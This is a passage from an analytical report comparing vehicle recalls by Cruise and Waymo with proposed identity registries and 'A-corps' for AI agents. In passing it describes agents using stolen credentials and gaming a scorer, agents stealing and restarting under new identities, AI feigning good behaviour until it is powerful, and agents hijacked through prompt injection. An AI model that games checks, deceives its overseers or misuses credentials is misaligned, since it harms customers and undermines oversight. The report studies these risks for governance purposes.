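The car's behavior alone might have justified the suspension, so it is hard to tell how the DMV would have treated a more candid company. In January 2026 a car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported the collision the same day, according to NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo's taxis kept running. The comparison is weak evidence that candor made the difference, because Waymo reported only minor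 injuries and the regulator was different.

Two weeks after the suspension, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). Cruise estimated that a similar collision could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did by late 2025, would have one every 5 to 50 weeks.

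The software recall could not correct the company's reports. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to Claims Journal (2024). A 2026 paper from the California Assembly Transportation Committee lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its driverless permits.

### Waymo's recalls

A recall doesn't necessarily take cars off the road. The company tells NHTSA about a safety defect, which vehicles have it and how it will correct them. Waymo can send new software to its whole fleet, and it had finished updating the cars before it filed three of these four reports:

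| Report filed | Vehicles | Fault | What the recall covered | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting chains and gates | Software before the 7 November 2024 release | New software on all cars by 26 December 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | Software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release | New software on all cars by 17 November 2025 |
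| May 2026 | 3,791 | Entering floodwater on faster roads | Driverless systems before operating changes on 20 April 2026 | Restrictions by weather and place until a final remedy is ready |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | Systems capable of driverless freeway driving | A freeway pause, then new software on all cars by 29 June 2026 |

The evidence behind Waymo's recalls varied. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers over two years. The flood recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), followed a single event in which an empty car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. Waymo restricted the fleet that day and decided on a recall four days later. One event was enough because the other cars ran the same system and could encounter the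 same conditions.

#### The school buses

NHTSA began investigating about 2,000 Waymo cars in October 2025 after a single media report of one driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Given how far the fleet drove and what Waymo had told the agency, NHTSA judged the likelihood of similar earlier incidents to be "high" (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In November, NHTSA official Tanya Topka cited a letter from Austin's school district that documented 19 such cases (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). She asked whether Waymo would stop driving there when children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested.

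Waymo traced the fault to its 20 August release. Its cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and some cars wrongly detected that they were blocking a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that the feature had not caused this behavior before. The fault therefore came from the combination of the existing feature and the new predictions, much as Robin's false promises came from a combination in the replay example.

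The new software didn't end the incidents. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. A record filed only under the car's software version would leave out the worker's mistake.

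In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Both statements could be true if most of the later violations happened before March. Either way, a completed update is clearly not enough for NHTSA to close the case.

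#### The freeways

The July 2026 recall followed six incidents in Phoenix and seven around San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says Waymo's cars had failed to recognise construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another construction zone near San Francisco. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV banned driverless Waymos from California's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The cars may still use other streets, and the freeway ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

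The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. That is consistent with the DMV's freeway ban, because good driving on city streets can hide a fault that appears only around freeway construction. The DMV also had more precise powers than when it suspended Cruise. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), rules adopted in April 2026 allow it to impose targeted restrictions on a fleet. Those powers, and any difference in candour between the two companies, may explain why Waymo kept most of its service.

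Waymo stopped freeway driving in other states too, and on 19 November it filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no final remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other concerned how its cars respond to police directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already completed an update for it.

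### Applying the rule to language models

The regulators in these cases follow a rough rule, although none states it in full. Their response covers all the machines they suspect share the cause of the failure, and it extends to the operator when they doubt the operator's candour. Waymo's cases show that if a regulator can identify the conditions in which the fault appears, it can limit its restrictions to those conditions.

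The rule works well when the provider hosts the faulty model. OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o resembled a recall because it replaced the version behind the complaints for every ChatGPT user. One failure can also be strong evidence about other copies of the same weights, as the earlier calculations showed.

This approach is harder to apply when the fault depends on how each customer has configured the model. Waymo owns all the cars it recalled and knows what software each one runs. Suppose 2,000 businesses rent the model behind Robin, and 150 of them have vague refund instructions that lead it to make false promises. Withdrawing the model would disrupt 1,850 businesses whose instructions are fine, while correcting only Robin would leave the other 149 faulty systems running. A notice telling all 2,000 to check their refund instructions would be closer to an airworthiness directive.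 But the provider may not be able to verify that they did, and if anyone can download the weights, it may not know whom to notify.

Operating conditions are also much easier to define for driving than for conversation. The NTSB says Waymo's system drives itself only in specific areas or conditions, so California could bar it from freeways and still allow it on city streets. The bicycle shop could take away Robin's power to issue refunds, but it couldn't reliably keep Robin from talking to insistent customers, because a customer who starts out polite may become insistent. Even a restriction by subject can be too broad, as when Claude Fable 5's safeguards diverted a wide range of biology questions to another model.

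Violations are also easier to observe on roads. School buses have cameras that record passing cars, and police can issue citations. A false promise by Robin may go undetected unless the customer complains.

The part of the rule about candour may matter even more for language models, because outsiders can inspect so little of them. When xAI blamed Grok's instructions, not the underlying model, a regulator that trusted the company could have restricted only the public bot. A regulator that didn't trust xAI could have followed California's approach to Cruise and restricted every product that used the same model until the company provided evidence. But California could suspend Cruise's service because the company needed a permit to operate it, and businesses usually don't need a permit to offer a chatbot.

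## Proposed identifiers and registries, and the unit each chooses

Chatbots have no equivalent of an aircraft's serial number, which can be used to look up both the aircraft's design and its individual history. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed several kinds of register, in which an entry may stand for a conversation, a model, a running program, an agent that customers rate, or a company. The choice of unit determines whether an agent keeps its record when someone replaces its weights or rewrites its prompt.

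### An ID for each conversation

Chan and colleagues would give every instance its own ID, so each of Robin's forty Saturday conversations would have one. The ID contains an identifier, which is a unique string, and a set of attributes, which are facts about the instance or links to them. Attributes could include past incidents, test results, the system prompt, and any other AI systems the instance has created or is running.

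Like an aircraft's tail number, the ID can also lead to broader records, such as incidents involving the same customer or every shop that rents the same model version. Chan and colleagues also suggest grouping instances by a shared property, such as harmful instructions in their prompts. These broader links would matter most to the next customer, because a new conversation has no history. An instance's own incidents would be more useful if agents ran for weeks or months.

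The ID's creator, most likely the company that runs the system, could digitally sign it with a private key, and anyone could use the matching public key to check who wrote it. Someone could still copy a genuine ID and attach it to a different instance, so Chan and colleagues want a secure link between the ID and the instance's output, similar to existing labels for the origin of digital content.

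None of this guarantees that the ID's contents are true. If the bicycle shop signs an ID that includes last month's system prompt, the signature will be valid even though the record is wrong. The shop could also be mistaken about the weights, because the provider can change the model behind an alias and outside audits only sometimes detect the change.

A change of weights or prompt between conversations causes little difficulty, since the next conversation gets a new ID. A change during a conversation is harder to handle. For example, when Claude Fable 5 passes a biology question to Opus 4.8, two models are involved in what is arguably still one instance as Chan and colleagues define it. They mention that identifiers may eventually need to cover only the part of an instance's run between two given times, which would solve this problem.

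IDs can also link an instance to others that it creates. An investigator could then trace an influence campaign in which one agent launches a separate agent for each target. But in the Hugging Face intrusion, such links wouldn't have shown that one agent was assigning work to hundreds of others, because OpenAI had launched them all.

### Separate identities for the model, the agent and the process

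Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of identity. The *model* is the trained artifact, and the *agent* is a configured deployment with its prompt, persona and tools. A *workload* is one running process, and a *delegated* identity is the authority that any of these holds on behalf of a person or organisation. Some of the identifiers are hashes, like Git's commit identifiers, so changing a single weight or word produces a different identifier.

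The last two columns of this table apply the scheme to Robin, assuming that the shop runs the scaffold and rents the model:

| Level | What could identify it | If the provider replaces the weights | If the shop edits the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights | Identity changes | No change |
| Agent | Agent card and hash of the prompt | No change | Identity changes |
| Workload | Short-lived certificate for the running process | No change | Depends on where the shop stores the prompt |
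| Delegated authority | Token showing what the shop permits | No change | No change |

A record under any one of these identifiers would miss at least one of the two changes. The most mature technology identifies workloads. A standard called SPIFFE checks properties of a program, such as which software package it came from, before issuing a certificate. For Robin, this would confirm that the shop's genuine scaffold was running, but not which model it was using. Otsuka and colleagues stress that no current authentication method shows what an agent will do next.

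Agent cards offer even less assurance. In A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, an operator publishes a card listing the agent's name, address and skills. The operator may sign the card, but no outsider confirms its contents. The shop could publish Robin's card once and leave it unchanged every time it switched Robin to a new model.

Otsuka and colleagues describe a much stricter proposal, which puts a hash of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document. Any change to the model then invalidates the identity, so a provider can't run an untested model under a trusted name. The shop couldn't calculate this hash because it never holds the weights, so the provider would have to supply and sign it. The bigger drawback is that each harmless improvement would give Robin a new identity with no track record. A link from the new identity to the old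 one would let readers decide how much of the earlier record to count.

Delegated identity is more useful for accountability than for prediction. The shop might authorise Robin to refund up to $200. If Robin handed part of the task to a second agent, that agent's permission should be no broader than Robin's. Otsuka and colleagues find that current standards handle one handover well. By the third or fourth handover, no system in use can prove which human authorised the action, so a customer with a complaint might never find anyone responsible.

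### Ratings that follow a registered agent

Some designs store an agent's reputation in the register itself. ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025, is a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, a public database that no single company controls. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes its three registers. The identity register gives each agent a unique token, which links to an agent card and records the blockchain address that controls the agent. Clients leave scores and other feedback in the reputation register. The third register holds supporting evidence, such as a hardware check on the program the agent runs.

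The entry therefore refers to whatever the holder of that address chooses to run. The holder could replace the weights or rewrite the prompt and keep the token and its ratings. These tokens are also transferable, so someone could buy a well-rated agent's token and attach a worse system to it. Evidence in the third register might reveal the change, if the operator supplied it and customers looked. The standard also lets each marketplace combine feedback in its own way, so the same agent could have a good score on one site and a mediocre one on another.

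Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a more detailed record, in which each completed task adds an entry with seven fields: the agent, the task, the method of checking, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time, and any later dispute or penalty. The system keeps a separate "reputation card" for each type of work and gives more weight to recent results and rigorous checks. It keeps the detailed evidence in ordinary storage and puts cryptographic codes on a blockchain to expose later tampering.

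Their example is a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate, but only automated scanners have checked its ten security tasks. The other has completed only 50 debugging tasks, with an 88 per cent success rate, but also 30 security audits, with an 85 per cent success rate according to expert reviewers. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent, but with separate cards the second gets the job.

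That is a sensible way to keep irrelevant successes out of a record, and a shop could use it to separate Robin's refund decisions from its answers about tyre sizes. But none of the seven fields contains the model, its version or the prompt. Thirty audits are already a small sample, and 26 successes would be consistent with a true rate of about 70 to 95 per cent. If the agent changed models after the twentieth audit, only the last ten would describe the system the customer is about to hire. The weighting towards recent results would correct for this only gradually. Chishti and colleagues' framework is conceptual and untested, so a version field would be easy to add now.

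### When a new identity is cheap

An agent with a bad record may prefer to abandon it. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that decides in each period whether to work honestly or to steal from its customers and start again. Its reputation consists of its average score and the amount of evidence behind that score. Both attract business, which makes a good reputation more valuable to keep but also gives the agent more money to steal.

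Suppose customers entrust an established agent with $1,000 in each period. It earns a 6 per cent fee if it is honest, or it can steal 70 per cent once. Returning under a new name costs $50, and a newcomer attracts only $10 of business per period. These proportions match the baseline in Gatta and colleagues' numerical analysis. The results below come from a simplified case in which reputations barely change except when an agent restarts.

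If the agent values next period's dollar at 90 cents, honest work is worth $600 in total, and stealing is worth about $655. An agent that values it at 95 cents should stay honest, because honest work is worth $1,200 and stealing about $661. A deposit can deter the less patient agent. If it must put up $300 and would lose it by stealing, stealing is worth only about $355. Honest work is still worth $570, assuming tying up the deposit costs $3 per period.

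Gatta and colleagues also compared a forced restart with a lower score under the same identity as penalties for misconduct. In their numerical results, the restart generally deterred misconduct in more situations. An agent that keeps its identity also keeps the long history that attracts customers. Adding one bad rating to thousands of good ones in a register may therefore be a weaker punishment than a reader would expect.

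A restart is a punishment only because customers distrust newcomers, and Friedman and Resnick found that distrust hard to avoid. The person behind the agent can still try again. Gatta and colleagues distinguish a protocol identity, which is the token, from an economic identity, which can be traced to someone who would suffer lasting consequences. ERC-8004 provides only a protocol identity. A bad record would follow Robin's owner to the next agent only if the register also listed the shop or a person behind it.

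### A company for AIs to run

Arbel and colleagues want a register entry to lead to a human, which they call thin identity, and to respond to penalties as a single agent, which they call thick identity. Their example of the twins Anna and Betty illustrates that a penalty deters only if it reaches whatever has the goals, which may be one twin or both.

They doubt that any fixed layer reliably has one set of goals. Two copies of the same weights may have different goals, for instance if one is told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. An instance can be too small a unit, because seventeen copies working on one task may share a goal, and shutting one down may barely affect their progress. A thread has the same problem, and its operator can also change its goal by replacing the model and instructions. Outsiders can't easily tell which instances share a goal by observing them,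 since two may behave alike for different reasons.

The proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public register would list its owners and public keys, and could list what each key permits. The AI in charge would hold a private key, sign the A-corp's actions with it, and issue limited permissions to other AIs, such as permission to inspect the settings of a home network or to spend up to $100. A bank would check the signature and the limit without needing to know which model acted.

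Arbel and colleagues expect the right unit to emerge from how control over the A-corp's money is shared. An AI needs resources, especially computing power, whatever its goals. The AI managing the A-corp therefore has a reason to share full control only with AIs that have the same goals. The Istanbul agent might let the Copenhagen agent research taxis to the airport but not book flights, then extend its permissions if it proved reliable. A-corps whose managers judge badly will waste their money or lose it in lawsuits, and will fail. Over time, those that survive should behave like agents with consistent goals, even if nobody can say how many AIs each contains.

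An A-corp that replaces its weights keeps its debts and contracts, which suits a customer who is owed a refund. Its good record is less helpful for predicting its next action, because a different model may have produced that record. The record would be better evidence of how well the A-corp chooses and supervises its models, much as OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o is some evidence about its future releases.

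The human owners would normally lose no more than they invested, although courts could pursue their personal assets in cases such as fraud or inadequate funding. Limited liability creates a risk that an owner will put a little money into an A-corp, let it fail and register another without the old one's record. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and funding costs to discourage people from creating A-corps in bulk. Public ownership records should also help, because a cautious customer could look up the owner's previous A-corps.

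They deny treating software as human, saying that the scheme requires only goal-directed behavior, whether or not an AI feels anything. Another objection is that an AI might behave well until it had enough wealth to turn on people. They reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can at least see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. Owning property legally would also give AIs more to lose by breaking the law.

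The third objection is that successful A-corps could gradually take over the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that the profits of automation will go somewhere anyway, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also limit an A-corp's size according to its record of trustworthiness. Such a limit would require a reliable track record and a rule for how much of it carries over when the A-corp changes models.

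### Whether the incentives work on present systems

To persuade sceptics that AIs respond to incentives, Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models face changing legal payoffs. Responding to penalties described in a prompt is only part of what a model would need to do to run an A-corp as they envisage. It would also have to protect money for months in pursuit of goals that lasted as long.

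Robin doesn't fit that description. Each instance ends with its conversation, probably long before a customer sues, and it won't remember the outcome. The shop could warn Robin about lawsuits in the system prompt, but then much of the effect would come from the shop's wording. Robin also wouldn't necessarily gain if the A-corp prospered. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that a human owner might take the profits, though they think some owners would let successful AIs spend a share on the AIs' own goals.

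The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a better test, because many ran for hours and pooled their work. Their attempts to fool the scorer support the claim that agents react to incentives, but also suggest that agents may cheat when misconduct is hard to detect. An A-corp that had already lost its money would have as little reason to behave as the agents that expected to fail.

The same agents used stolen credentials, which is a serious problem for a scheme that depends on private keys. Under Arbel and colleagues' rules, anyone who signs with an A-corp's key acts as the A-corp, so a thief could spend its money and the A-corp would be blamed. An attacker might not even have to steal the key. Otsuka and colleagues describe how an attacker can use hostile text in a message or web page to take control of an agent while all its credentials remain valid.

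Arbel and colleagues expect competition to eliminate A-corps that guard their keys badly. That would take time, and meanwhile the failures would harm customers and bystanders. Models may also change too fast for the lessons to apply. Fable 5.1 came only three months after Fable 5, so by the time many A-corps had failed while using one model, their successors might be using another.

For systems like Robin, an A-corp would therefore mainly influence its human owner, who could improve the prompt or choose another provider. An ordinary company already influences its owner in this way. The argument is more plausible for a long-running agent with lasting memory and a budget it controls, but there is little evidence yet of how such an agent would respond to losing money.

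### What companies use and governments require

Many organisations can't yet tell their agents apart. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, a software vendor, in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations gave agents their own identities. Another 45.6 per cent ran them on shared API keys, the codes programs use to log in to a service. If the bicycle shop's customer-service, stock and advertising agents shared one key, the shop could tell from the payment log that its software had issued an improper refund, but not which agent was responsible.

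In the same survey, organisations reported 82 per cent confidence in their ability to govern their agents, yet on average they actively monitored or secured only 47.1 per cent of them. Just 24.4 per cent had full visibility into communication between agents. A vendor has a commercial interest in finding such problems, so these figures are rough guides at best. They also concern access and monitoring, and a company could give every agent its own login without keeping a useful history of what each one did.

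Better systems exist. Otsuka and colleagues report that the company Block uses SPIFFE and related identity and permission standards in its live systems. This is good evidence that giving individual processes their own identities is practical. It is weaker evidence that registers of conduct are practical, because they need outsiders to report incidents and agree on what counts as an incident.

Opinions differ on whether registration should be compulsory. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments. For example, a payment service might restrict how often an agent without an ID can make requests, but not block it entirely. They note that HTTPS, the system of certificates for secure websites, became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers and search engines promoted it.

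Arbel and colleagues think the law will eventually have to require A-corps for agents that deal with the public. A pedestrian can't choose which company's car hits her, and a money launderer may prefer an agent that nobody can identify. But Otsuka and colleagues warn that when companies block agents without approved credentials, employees may move useful ones to channels that nobody monitors. Strict rules would hurt small operators most, since they are less able to afford the necessary systems even if their agents are trustworthy.

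Existing rules mostly apply to broad units. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but Chan and colleagues point out that people may still not know which one. China keeps an official record of each registered AI service that is open to the public, according to Otsuka and colleagues. Singapore's cybersecurity agency focuses more on individual agents, calling on organisations to keep a register of trusted agents and verify their credentials. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents.

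The "critical safety incidents" defined in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Arbel and colleagues object that the law doesn't specify how to attribute such deception when a system runs as millions of instances, launches other agents or shares its weights with other products. If a report named only the model, a business using the same weights with a different prompt and safeguards couldn't tell whether the incident was relevant to its own system.

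Road safety reports can be much more specific. Waymo's recall over school buses covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, so anyone reading a complaint from that autumn could check whether the car had the faulty version. A release date was enough because Waymo controlled all the software in its cars. A report on Robin would need the provider's version string and the shop's prompt, which the two companies would currently have to supply separately.
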